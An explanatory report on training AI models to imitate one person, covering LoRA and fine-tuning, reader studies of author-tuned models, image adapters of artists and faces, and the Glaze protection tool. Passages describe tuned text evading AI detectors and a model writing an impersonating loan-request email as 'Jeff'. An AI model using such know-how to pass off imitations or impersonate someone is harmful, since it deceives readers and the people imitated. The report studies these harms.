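# Training AI models to imitate one person: methods, harms, law and platform rules

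## How a general model is narrowed to one person

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) bought English translations of the South Korean novelist Han Kang's books, cut them into short passages and trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on them. They then gave the trained model a summary of a scene they had kept out of the training, in which a woman alone in early winter gives birth and the baby dies. The model produced a passage in short, flat sentences, in which the mother "filled the biggest rice bowl with water" and put it on the gas to boil. Ordinary GPT-4o, given the same summary and twenty samples of Han Kang's prose, described steam "curling upward like the last prayers of the desperate".

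The trained version, a single-person model, is a general AI model that someone has trained further on the output or likeness of one identifiable person so that it makes new text, pictures or speech in that person's manner. The idea predates today's chatbots. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) describes a Twitter bot that an MIT postdoc built in 2016 to imitate Donald Trump's tweets. Its output clearly resembled his tweets but was mostly incoherent, and nobody could tell the bot what to write about. General models can now write coherently on a requested topic, so someone building an imitation only needs to add the person's manner.

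### Weights and fine-tuning

A general model is trained on the work of very many people and can be used for many tasks. It consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it converts an input into an output. The largest language models have more than a trillion weights. In training, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts this initial training at tens of trillions of tokens. Most image generators are trained to remove noise from a picture using a caption as a guide, which also involves adjusting weights.

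Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To fine-tune a model on one author, Chakrabarty and colleagues spent a median of $81, including $3 for generating text. At $25 per million tokens, the other $78 covered training on about three million tokens. The original training used millions of times as many. A model fine-tuned on Han Kang's books therefore learned its grammar, and what a gas burner is for, from other people's writing. Her books change which sentences it chooses, but it could already have produced most of them.

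To learn an author's style from novels, the model needs examples of a request followed by the right response, but nobody wrote requests for the passages in those novels. Chakrabarty and colleagues generated them from the text. They cut each book into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. The description, with an instruction to write in the author's style, became the request, and the original passage became the response. After training on many such pairs, the model turns a new description into a new passage. This method, called instruction back-translation, works on almost any writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues used it on the novelist Tony Tulathimutte's two books and on 22 books by Haruki Murakami, and an email-writing system called Panza applies it to a private person's sent mail.

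### What an adapter is

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so it produces a second model as large as the original. By 2021 this had become awkward because each tuned copy of GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, took up 350 gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA* to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small correction that is added to them. Such a correction is called an adapter, and low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is now the most common way to make one.

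A model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W that the trainer chooses to adapt, LoRA substitutes

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the original matrix, which stays fixed. Training changes only B and A, two thin matrices. The rank r is the small dimension that B and A share, and α is a constant that scales the correction.

Suppose the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the trainer picks a rank r of 16. Matrix A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 16. Matrix B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and expands those 16 numbers back to 4,096. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained weights as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, which here is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072. Full fine-tuning would train all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, so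 LoRA trains 0.78% as many. If α is 32, a common setting, then α/r is 2, and LoRA doubles BA before adding it to W.

Training starts with B full of zeros, so BA is also zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. Any later difference comes from the new examples. The saving also limits what training can change, because a rank-16 correction can shift a matrix's output in only 16 independent directions, however long training runs. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs few directions, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. Their tasks included summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries. They did not test whether imitating a novelist's style needs equally few directions.

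Adapters are socially important mostly because they are small and take less computing power to train. At two bytes per number, the correction in the example takes about 0.26 megabytes, against 34 for the full matrix. A model contains many such matrices, and the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives tens of megabytes as the usual size of a whole adapter, which is small enough to email or post on a website. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, at rank 4, and cut the file for each tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions plus one shared copy of GPT-3 came to 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would have taken 35 terabytes. The savings in training were smaller. The graphics memory required fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and Thinking Machines calculate that LoRA does slightly more than two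 thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, because it skips only the updating of W and still has to run the signal through the whole model and back.

An adapter holds corrections to one particular set of weights, so anyone who downloads an adapter of an actor or a painter must load it into the base model it was trained for. This is less of an obstacle when the base model is open, because its weights are free to download. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains that users can run or alter an open model on their own machines, out of the developer's sight, but can reach a closed model only through its developer's website or programming interface, where the developer can monitor and refuse requests.

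Despite the popularity of adapters, sources disagree about whether they work as well as full fine-tuning. SiliconANGLE (2025) repeats the common warning that models trained with LoRA often produce poorer output. Thinking Machines compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, and found equal performance on small and medium datasets as long as the adapters covered all the model's layers and had enough capacity for the data. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another, and that choice turns out to reduce quality. Thinking Machines sells a LoRA training service, so it has an interest in the answer, and it tested on instructions and reasoning problems rather than any individual's prose.

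A LoRA adapter is unlikely to be too small to imitate one author. According to a rule of thumb repeated in the Virginia module, LoRA works well when the adapter has at least as many trained numbers as the training answers have tokens. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, training on the most expensive author cost $276, enough for at most about 11 million tokens. A rank-16 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has roughly 44 million trained numbers.

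However, models trained by the two methods can differ even when they score equally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, decomposed the weight matrices that each method produces and found very different structures. A finding about the side effects of one method may therefore not apply to the other.

### Four routes to an imitation

The most accessible method is in-context prompting, which involves no training. The user needs access to a general model, open or closed, and enough of the target's work to show the model what to imitate. For famous people, a name may be enough. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a fantasy novel that went on sale with a prompt asking for another writer's style accidentally left in the text. Their own prompts were far more elaborate, each containing twenty excerpts from across an author's career, a description of the author's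 voice that doctoral students of English literature had helped prepare, and a summary of the scene to write. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so the user has to supply all this again with every request, and it must fit within the model's input limit.

Retrieval automates the choice of samples. The user stores a person's archive (letters, posts, lecture notes) in searchable form, and for each request a program finds the most relevant pieces and adds them to the prompt. This requires some software and a larger collection than prompting does, but like prompting, it requires no training or access to weights. It suits imitations that should reflect what the person knew or had said about a subject, because the passages supply content as well as style. One such system, PEARL, adds a user's past writing to the prompt when drafting social media posts.

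To train an adapter, the builder needs a set of training examples and either a downloaded open model or a company willing to run the training. Iofinova and colleagues report that training on about 75 emails scored as well on one standard measure of similarity as training on hundreds, and that the training takes a few hours on a graphics card costing around $1,200. The trained model runs on a good laptop, where it writes a 200-word email in about 20 seconds. They also cite two research groups that found training much better than retrieval alone at capturing a person's style, one of them even when retrieval used a stronger model. Those experiments used models from 2024 or before, and newer general models may imitate better from a prompt. Builders can also combine methods, and one of the two groups used an adapter and retrieval together.

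Full fine-tuning needs the same examples but far more hardware. Thinking Machines estimates that it usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, because training must store several extra numbers for every weight. There is seldom a reason to pay for the extra hardware when the training set is the size of one person's output.

People without suitable hardware can pay a service to train a model for them. Chakrabarty and colleagues made their 30 author models with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where customers upload examples and can use the tuned model but can't download its weights. OpenAI is closing that service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new training from January 6, 2027, though existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their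 base models. Other services are still available, including Thinking Machines' Tinker, which opened to the general public in December 2025. The Decoder reports that Tinker trains LoRA adapters on open models from Meta and Alibaba, including one with 235 billion weights.

### Style, identity and expression

A model can copy three different things from a person, and people arguing about imitation often go wrong by confusing them. Style is the manner of the work, such as its sentence length, palette, habits of phrasing, or the subjects an author returns to. Expression is the work itself, the particular words in their order or the particular picture. Identity is whatever identifies the person, such as a name, a face or the sound of a voice.

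The new Han Kang passage copies her style but almost none of her expression. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared it with all her books in the training set and found only one shared phrase, five words long. A model that recited a page of *The White Book* would be copying her expression. Image adapters trained on real people reproduce their identity. Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 35,000 of these adapters on public sites, and report that making one can take as few as 20 images and 15 minutes of training.

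Style can also be used to take someone's identity. Iofinova and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the messages of an Enron employee called Jeff, whose emails became public along with the company's, and asked it for a note to a friend. The model wrote, in Jeff's clipped style, that he had broken his phone and needed a loan, and signed off "Best, Jeff". The email copies no sentence worth protecting, and Jeff's style has no literary market. The harm would come from a friend believing that Jeff wrote it. In contrast, a Han Kang pastiche published under its real maker's name deceives nobody about who wrote it, even if it costs the novelist sales.

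Copyright gives the creator of a work control over copying it, but it protects expression, not style. Fair use is the American defence that permits some copying without permission. Courts judge it on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. The right of publicity protects a person's identity by giving them control over the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness, and it doesn't cover style by itself either. Copyright can still apply when a model imitates a novelist's style, because training the model on novels requires copying them, even if it never reproduces a sentence from them.

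General models raise all of these problems too. Their developers copied millions of books, and ordinary GPT-4o tried to imitate Han Kang's writing on request without special training. Some of the objections to single-person models therefore apply to AI models in general. This section needs to explain how training on one person instead of millions changes things for the person imitated and for everyone who has to judge or govern the result. That requires comparing the narrowed model with the same general model given a good prompt, and the fullest comparisons of that kind concern writers.

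## Models trained on one writer's books

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether readers who don't know where a passage came from would choose an AI model's imitation of a novelist over a trained writer's, and whether training the model on that novelist's books changes their choice. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

### From ebooks to a tuned model

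Five doctoral students of English literature helped choose 50 authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf and Sally Rooney. For each of 30 living authors on the list, the team trained a separate GPT-4o model on the author's complete works, using instruction back-translation, which paired each passage with a description of its events.

The descriptions leave a good deal for the model to fill in. The paper's supplement includes one for the opening of Annie Ernaux's *Shame*, in which the narrator's father tries to kill her mother one Sunday in June. GPT-4o's description keeps the Mass, the lunch, the quarrel and the scythe, but leaves out the cakes from the baker, the comedy on the radio and the oilcloth on the table. To reconstruct the passage, the model must learn what kind of detail Ernaux would add and how she would phrase it. The team trained most models on three passes through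 their author's books, but used only one pass for Margaret Atwood, Kazuo Ishiguro, Haruki Murakami and Salman Rushdie, who have published a great deal.

In the rare cases where a tuned model repeated the author's wording or left out part of the requested content, the team generated another passage. Before showing the passages to readers, they had ordinary GPT-4o correct the grammar and any "awkward construction/ logical inconsistency". A publisher could easily do the same, but the results describe this whole process, not the raw output of a tuned model.

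### What readers chose

The human competitors were 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, nearly all taking or holding a Master of Fine Arts degree. They earned $75 per excerpt of up to 450 words and had no deadline. Three writers imitated each author, using the same instructions and samples as the prompted models (GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro). That gave 150 pairs of human and AI excerpts. Each tuned model wrote one excerpt, which was paired with each of the three human imitations of the same author, giving another 90 pairs.

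The 28 writers also judged the excerpts, though never their own, alongside 516 college-educated general readers from the United States and Britain. For quality, the judges chose the better written of the two excerpts. For stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. They made 10,920 judgements, 4,320 of them on the tuned models.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that readers chose the AI's excerpts more often than the human writers'. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Trained readers chose the tuned model's excerpt for fidelity 74% of the time, so its odds were about 2.86 and the human excerpt's were about 0.35. Dividing 2.86 by 0.35 gives an odds ratio of about 8.16. Because every win for the AI is a loss for the human, this ratio is the square of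 the AI's odds. Someone who misread 8.16 as eight wins for every loss would expect the AI to win 89% of the time instead of 74%.

| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: AI chosen | Tuned: odds ratio | Tuned: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, fidelity | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
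| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The trained readers reversed their verdict on both fidelity and quality, though the reversal was large on fidelity and modest on quality. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's share on quality runs from 52% to 64%, so the tuned models were at least competitive with these writers and probably somewhat better.

General readers already preferred the prompted models' prose, and training on the author's books mainly improved the likeness. With these readers, GPT-4o alone rose from 53% to 80% on fidelity, but only from 62% to 70% on quality. The two stages used different sets of authors, so these gaps are approximate. Still, most of general readers' preference for AI prose over human prose existed before the models were trained on a single author's books. These readers also agreed very little with each other about quality. On a scale where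 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.12 for the tuned excerpts, compared with 0.67 for the trained readers.

When Chakrabarty and colleagues broke the results down by author, the AI won more than half the comparisons for 29 of 30 authors on fidelity and for 28 on quality. (Earlier versions of the paper, with fewer general readers, give different counts.) Readers chose the imitation of Roxane Gay for fidelity 99% of the time and the imitation of Tony Tulathimutte only 18% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues write in the supplement that some voices resist imitation, but the Tulathimutte figure is weak evidence that machines can't copy his style, because each author's figure rests on one AI passage and about seven eighths of the votes came from general readers. The supplement also includes comments on the Tulathimutte passage from three trained readers. All three preferred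 it to the human version for quality, and two praised its narrative voice.

The whole result for tuned models therefore depends on 30 passages, however many people read them. The statistics account for each reader judging many pairs, but not for chance variation in the passage each model produced. The overall finding is still credible because the AI came out ahead for 28 or 29 authors, which a few lucky passages couldn't explain.

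### Why training changed the verdict

The supplement illustrates what trained readers disliked. Asked to imitate Junot Díaz's story about a man whose fiancée finds he has cheated with fifty women, Gemini wrote of "a suffocating blanket of remorse", and all three trained readers preferred the human version. The model tuned on Díaz's books called the man a "papi chulo" and had the fiancée threaten to chop off his "little pito", and all three preferred the AI version.

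Tuning also made the text harder for software to detect. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written and 3% (one of thirty) of the tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the tuned ones. Neither detector flagged any human excerpt. Prompted excerpts with higher Pangram scores got fewer votes from trained readers, who weren't told which texts were machine-written. General readers didn't penalise detectable text.

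To find out what the trained readers were reacting to, the team had Claude list possible clichés in every excerpt. Two of the researchers separately crossed out the ones that weren't clichés, and the team kept only phrases that both had left in. They then calculated each excerpt's cliché density, the share of its words that fall inside those phrases. Using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third, they estimated that cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detector score and trained readers' preference when the excerpts were prompted, and 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero, when they were tuned.

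The paper's abstract claims more than the analysis can support when it says that the reversal happens because fine-tuning removes quirks such as clichés. Clichés explain only about a sixth of the penalty. Pangram also gives nearly every tuned excerpt a low score, which leaves little variation for clichés or anything else to explain.

The study's most important gap for judging single-person models is that it also has no model trained on many novelists at once. Developers train chat models to be polite and safe, and Chakrabarty and colleagues blame this for the bland voice of prompted GPT-4o. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), an essay on why machines struggle with fiction, similarly suggests that safety training may discourage conflict and transgression. If so, training on good novels by many writers might remove the chatbot style just as well as training on Díaz. It's hard to see how those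 novels would teach Díaz's particular blend of Spanish, slang and jokes, so the gain in fidelity probably comes from training on his work alone, but the gain in quality may not.

The prompted models also saw only twenty excerpts of the author's writing, while the tuned models saw all of it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the tuned models saw 583 times as many tokens on average. Within the tuned group, though, more text didn't help. The training sets ranged from 0.89 million tokens for Tulathimutte to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk, but their size explained less than 2% of the variation between authors on either question. An author with two books is apparently as vulnerable to imitation as one with twenty. However, the study used only one test passage per author, so it could easily miss a moderate effect, and it doesn't cover writers who have published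 only a few stories.

### What the imitation costs

The median cost of $81 per author includes generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. The writers in the study would charge $25,000 for a manuscript that long, so Chakrabarty and colleagues report a saving of 99.7%. The highest cost for any author was $276, about 1% of the writers' fee.

Almost all of that saving comes from using a general model, before any training on one author's books. A prompted model produces 100,000 words for $3. Training adds a median of $78, but only once, and each further 100,000 words in the same author's style costs another $3. For anyone producing many books, the added cost of training is therefore close to nothing per book.

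However, the $25,000 buys a finished manuscript, while the $81 buys only raw text. At 450 words a passage, a novel needs more than 220 passages with consistent characters and events. Someone has to plan them, choose among them and join them up. The paper states clearly that it leaves out this work, which could easily cost more than everything it counts.

### The writers see their own choices

Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed the same contest with a separate panel of 131 lay judges, taking the majority vote on each pair. Trained judges preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7% of pairs when the AI was only prompted, and the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs after training. Lay judges leaned towards the AI on quality both times, and their preferences did not differ significantly between the prompted and tuned versions of GPT-4o. These results agree with the main study, but the paper uses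 the same 28 writers and the same design, so it isn't an independent replication.

Its new material covers the judges' reasons and reactions. Lay judges tended to prefer text that flowed and was easy to follow. One of them read an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences, and asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Trained judges wrote longer explanations and cited particular images, the narrator's point of view and whether a passage explained too much.

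Some weeks later, 21 of the 28 writers agreed to an interview. Each received fifteen pairs of excerpts beforehand. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI excerpt to a colleague's. One writer felt "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at spotting AI prose. Another went back to their own work asking, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" A writer who had felt confident about imitating Roxane Gay began to doubt their grasp of language. Several decided that the value of writing lies in doing it, as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", regardless of what a machine can produce.

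The writers received only pairs that the AI had won, so the interviews were bound to be uncomfortable. Some of the winning text came from prompted models, so the writers' distress wasn't only about training on one author. Some writers also gave unflattering explanations for their losses. One compared the homogenising voice of AI with the "homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs", and another thought that the market already trains writers to think algorithmically about their books. If they are right, tuned models beat these writers partly because the writers had learned to write alike.

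### Newer models

All three prompted models in the contest date from 2024, so a newer general model with a good prompt might now match a tuned one. Tests on newer models have measured somewhat different things. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) prompted six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. They chose reviewers with unusually consistent styles and measured likeness with a program that places texts by the same person close together. The program placed most of the models' reviews far from the reviewer's own. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but largely by reusing sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than human authors repeat themselves.

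Getting a model to imitate an ordinary person through prompting was therefore still difficult at the start of 2026, at least with a simple prompt and little text from that person. A famous novelist is easier to imitate because a general model has already been trained on the novels and on reviews and essays about them.

*HyperStyler* (2026) tested a related task, rewriting an existing text in someone else's style. Human raters compared each rewrite with the original and chose which was closer to the target author's style. They chose the rewrite 61% of the time for the HyperStyler system, which was built for this task, and 47% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose rewrites did no better than the unchanged text. Llama 3.1, an older model, reached 59%, so general ability doesn't seem to decide success here.

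*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated judge to score models before and after fine-tuning, in English and Dutch. Scores for writing style and narrative voice rose from low or moderate to nearly the maximum. This extends the fidelity result to another language, although automated scores can't show what readers would prefer.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI. They treat it as independent corroboration, and it does support their finding that general readers like AI prose. But as they describe it, the quiz was about AI writing in general, not training on one author. A more direct test would repeat the contest with a current model that had an author's complete novels in its prompt.

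### From preference to lost sales

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that readers' preferences are evidence of real competition for authors, and they cite this as a reason not to treat author-specific training as fair use. A blind preference is still several steps from a lost sale, and the experiment doesn't test those steps.

Both published studies compared AI imitations with human imitations, not with the original writers' work. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* nonetheless summarises the research as finding that graduate students preferred AI imitations of Díaz and others "to the writers themselves", or couldn't tell them apart. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left out the originals because judges might recognise them or find them online, and they concede that their writers may not be very good mimics. Readers can buy Jhumpa Lahiri's own books, and preferring an AI imitation to a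 graduate student's doesn't show that they would accept it as a substitute for her work.

The novelist Vauhini Vara persuaded Chakrabarty to train a model on her books, then mixed its passages with her own, including some from a novel she hadn't published. According to Literary Hub, her longtime friend Karan Mahajan, a novelist who knows her writing well, could not tell them apart. The test was informal, and Vara had deliberately included passages of her own that she thought might pass for AI. It is still the more worrying result for authors, because the model's passages were compared with the author's own by a reader who knew her work well.

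The models also didn't have to invent characters, events or their order, because each worked from a detailed summary of a scene the author had already written. Readers then judged at most 450 words, which is a fair test of sentences, but people also buy novels for plot and characters. Mahajan says he might choose a compelling story with slightly less of Vara's voice over a weaker story with all of it. This suggests that an imperfect imitation could sell, but only with a good story. *The AI Fiction Paradox* reports that careful fine-tuning reproduced many literary qualities fairly easily, while long-form fiction remained difficult.

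Readers in the contest didn't know which text came from a machine, whereas people who buy novels usually look for the author's name. One of the interviewed writers doubted that anybody wants a novel with "AI generated text" in place of that name. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether the preference would hold if readers knew, and add that people might buy the books anyway if the price were low enough. In some markets, buyers aren't told either. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon, and none of them disclosed whether it contained AI text.

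That study comes closest to measuring the harm itself. Dhillon co-wrote it, as Peter Krass notes for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, so it isn't fully independent of the reader studies. It matched the books to daily sales records up to June 2026. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up a larger share of the catalogue than of sales, but they still sold on a commercial scale. The study also found patterns consistent with dilution, in which each book earns less as similar books crowd the market.

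Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) reach a less pessimistic conclusion in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. New e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. More than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text, and readers used those books less. Authors who were already publishing kept up their output of books without AI, and another version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, concludes that AI has not displaced them. The two findings can both be true, because a novelist can write as many books as before and earn less from each one.

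Both studies measure AI books in general, most of which could come from an ordinary chatbot, and neither separates out books made with a model of one author. They are therefore better evidence about the large number of AI books than about the imitation of a particular novelist. They would also have trouble finding such imitations, because both identify AI text with detection software, and the detectors in the reader study each missed at least 29 of the 30 tuned excerpts. If the software behind the sales figures has the same weakness, it would count a novel written by the Han Kang model as a human competitor's work.

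## Models trained on one artist's pictures or one person's face

An image model can imitate some people from a name alone. The writer Andy Baio tested Stable Diffusion, an open image model released in August 2022, and reports in *Invasive Diffusion* (2022) that it drew Charlize Theron well, struggled with Danny DeVito, and failed with Baio himself, who had too few photos online for it to learn from. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Glaze* that a general model can imitate the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski when a prompt names him, because its training data contains many of his pictures labelled with his name. Such prompts can fail for artists with less work online. To imitate someone less famous, a user has to supply the pictures, and a handful can be enough.

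### How the model learns a new face or style

A text-to-image model first splits the prompt into tokens and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. The embeddings then guide a large network that starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. To train the network, the developer adds noise to a real picture, has the model estimate that noise, and measures the error:

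error = ‖ε − ε̂(x, v, W)‖²

Here ε is the noise the developer added, ε̂ is the model's estimate of that noise, x is the noisy picture, v is the embedded prompt and W is the model's weights. To add a new subject, someone reduces the same kind of error on a few pictures of that subject. Textual inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA differ in which numbers training changes.

Textual inversion changes only v, the embedding of a new word. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) call this word S* and pair it with three to five pictures of the subject in prompts such as "a photo of S*". Training keeps every model weight fixed and adjusts v until the model draws something close to the subject when prompted with S*. The user can then write new prompts such as "an oil painting of S*". To capture a style instead of a subject, they use the training prompt "a painting in the style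 of S*".

Textual inversion doesn't change the network, so the new word can only refer to something the network could already draw. The word works like a very exact description. When Gal and colleagues asked people to describe objects in up to 30 words, well enough for an artist to recreate them, the model's pictures from those descriptions looked less like the objects than its pictures from the new words did. Still, the method captures the gist of a subject better than its precise shape, and in 2022 Gal and colleagues considered it too inexact to forge convincing pictures of private people. They were more worried that users could copy an artist's style by training on the artist's pictures without consent, instead of paying for new ones.

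*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), which Google researchers published in the same month, labels each picture with a rare token and an ordinary noun, such as "a [V] dog", and retrains the whole network until that phrase produces the particular dog in the pictures. The noun links the animal to what the model has already learned about dogs. Because of this kind of link, a model could draw a cat from behind after training on only four pictures of it from the front.

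Retraining on so few pictures may make the model draw every dog as this dog, or keep repeating the poses in the training pictures. Ruiz and colleagues therefore have the original model generate pictures of ordinary dogs and include those in training. The total error is then the error on the subject's pictures plus a weighted error on the ordinary ones, so it rises if the model gets worse at drawing other dogs.

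In a test with 72 raters, the majority verdict on likeness favoured DreamBooth in 68% of comparisons and textual inversion in 22%, with the rest undecided. The 30 subjects were objects and pets, so the result doesn't show how well either method copies a human face.

DreamBooth produces a complete new model, which for Stable Diffusion in 2022 was a file of about four gigabytes. LoRA, as in a language model, leaves the weights W fixed and trains a small correction. Unlike a new word learned through textual inversion, that correction can change how the network draws. Small add-ons have become the usual way to customise image models. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected records of the models on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, up to January 2025. Adapters, which include both LoRA and textual inversion, made up 94% of the files, and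 complete models 4%.

### Hollie Mengert

In late 2022 Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, received an email linking to a Reddit thread about an AI model that imitated her style. A user had trained Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations with DreamBooth and released the model for anyone to use. People typed her name into the prompt to get her style.

Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student in Canada who wanted to make comic books, made the model. He told Baio that training took about two and a half hours on a rented processor and cost less than $2. He hadn't known Mengert's work before. Another Reddit user had been trying to train a model on it with poor results, and Kalu was helping.

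Mengert told Baio that she would have refused if Kalu had asked for permission. Even if she had agreed, her permission alone would not have made the model legitimate, because some of the pictures used to train it belonged to clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House.

The imitation didn't impress her either. She thought it picked up brush textures, colours and some shapes, which she called the most superficial part of art, while clients hire an illustrator for appealing characters. She didn't see her own decisions in the characters it drew. Her main objection was that "my name is attached to it". She said she could have distanced herself from a general tool for making stylised images, even if people made strange things with it.

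Kalu had argued on Reddit that there was "no functional difference" between using Stable Diffusion and training it further on one living artist, because anyone using the model was already helping to destroy the industry. He was right that the general model also depends on the work of artists whom nobody asked for permission. But it could imitate only artists who appeared often in its training data, and he had trained it on Mengert's work because he wanted a style it couldn't produce reliably. When Baio pressed him, Kalu conceded that this case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them".

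After hearing how Mengert felt, Kalu gave the model a generic name and added a note that Mengert was not affiliated with it. The model's page on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, still has instructions to type "holliemengert artstyle". Two days after the renaming, Kalu released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic book artist James Daly III.

### How close the imitations come, and what artists have lost

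Other artists have been more impressed than Mengert. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago showed artists original pictures alongside imitations from models trained on the same artist's work. Of those who responded, 77% called the imitation successful or very successful and 19% called it somewhat successful. Several said they could spot differences up close but doubted that the public would.

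This is weaker evidence than the reader experiments provide for novelists. The artists knew which pictures were imitations and had no human imitations for comparison. They also didn't compare a trained model with a well-prompted general model, so the survey can't show how much the training added. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that the trained model imitated some artists much better than others, and often missed the style of some. Both teams mainly used a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion, and newer models may do better.

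There is even less evidence of lost work. The Chicago survey had 1,207 respondents, about 4% of whom were not artists. Among the artists, 24% believed that AI art had already affected their job security, and another 53% expected it to do so within three years. The survey recorded opinions, not commissions or income, so it doesn't show that artists are losing their livelihoods to models that mimic their styles, as Shan and colleagues write in their introduction. The researchers also recruited respondents through professional networks while many artists were protesting against AI.

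The job security question covered AI art in general. A publisher who wants a cheap picture of a princess in a forest can get one from a general model without naming an artist, and an illustrator could lose that commission even if no model of her work existed. Models of named artists add another problem because their output can push the artist's own pictures down in search results. Independent artists find many of their clients online, so they could lose work even if the imitations are poor.

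The possibility that someone will train a model on their pictures can harm artists even if no one ever does. More than 95% of the artists posted work online, and 53% of those had reduced what they posted or expected to. Over half of that group thought posting less would significantly hurt their careers.

### Glaze and its limits

Shan and colleagues built Glaze, a free program, so that artists could advertise their work and still protect it. Before posting a picture, the artist runs it through Glaze, which makes small changes that people barely notice but that make the picture appear to an image model to be in a different style. Glaze first picks a style unlike the artist's, such as that of a Van Gogh oil painting, and creates a version of the picture in that style. Then it searches for small changes to the original that bring the model's numerical description of it closer to that of the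 Van Gogh version. Both versions show the same scene, so the changes mostly affect how the model represents style. A model trained on the altered pictures should associate the artist's name with the wrong style.

In the Chicago study, more than 93% of artists rated the protection as successful, and 92% found the changes small enough not to spoil the art. Most artists already have unprotected pictures online, so the team also tested the protection when only a quarter of an artist's work had it, and 87% still rated it as successful.

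Hönig and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They tested Glaze and two similar tools on five historical and five contemporary artists, and asked online raters to choose between imitations trained on protected pictures and imitations trained on the untouched originals. If a tool did nothing, raters would choose the imitation from protected pictures half the time, and if it worked perfectly, almost never. Against a moderately determined imitator, the median rate at which they chose it was above 40% for every tool. Glaze did worse than its makers had reported even when the imitator did not try to bypass it.

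These raters weren't artists, and artists might have noticed flaws they missed. Hönig and colleagues say that most artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' limits. They also argue that ordinary people's opinions matter because those people might buy the imitations.

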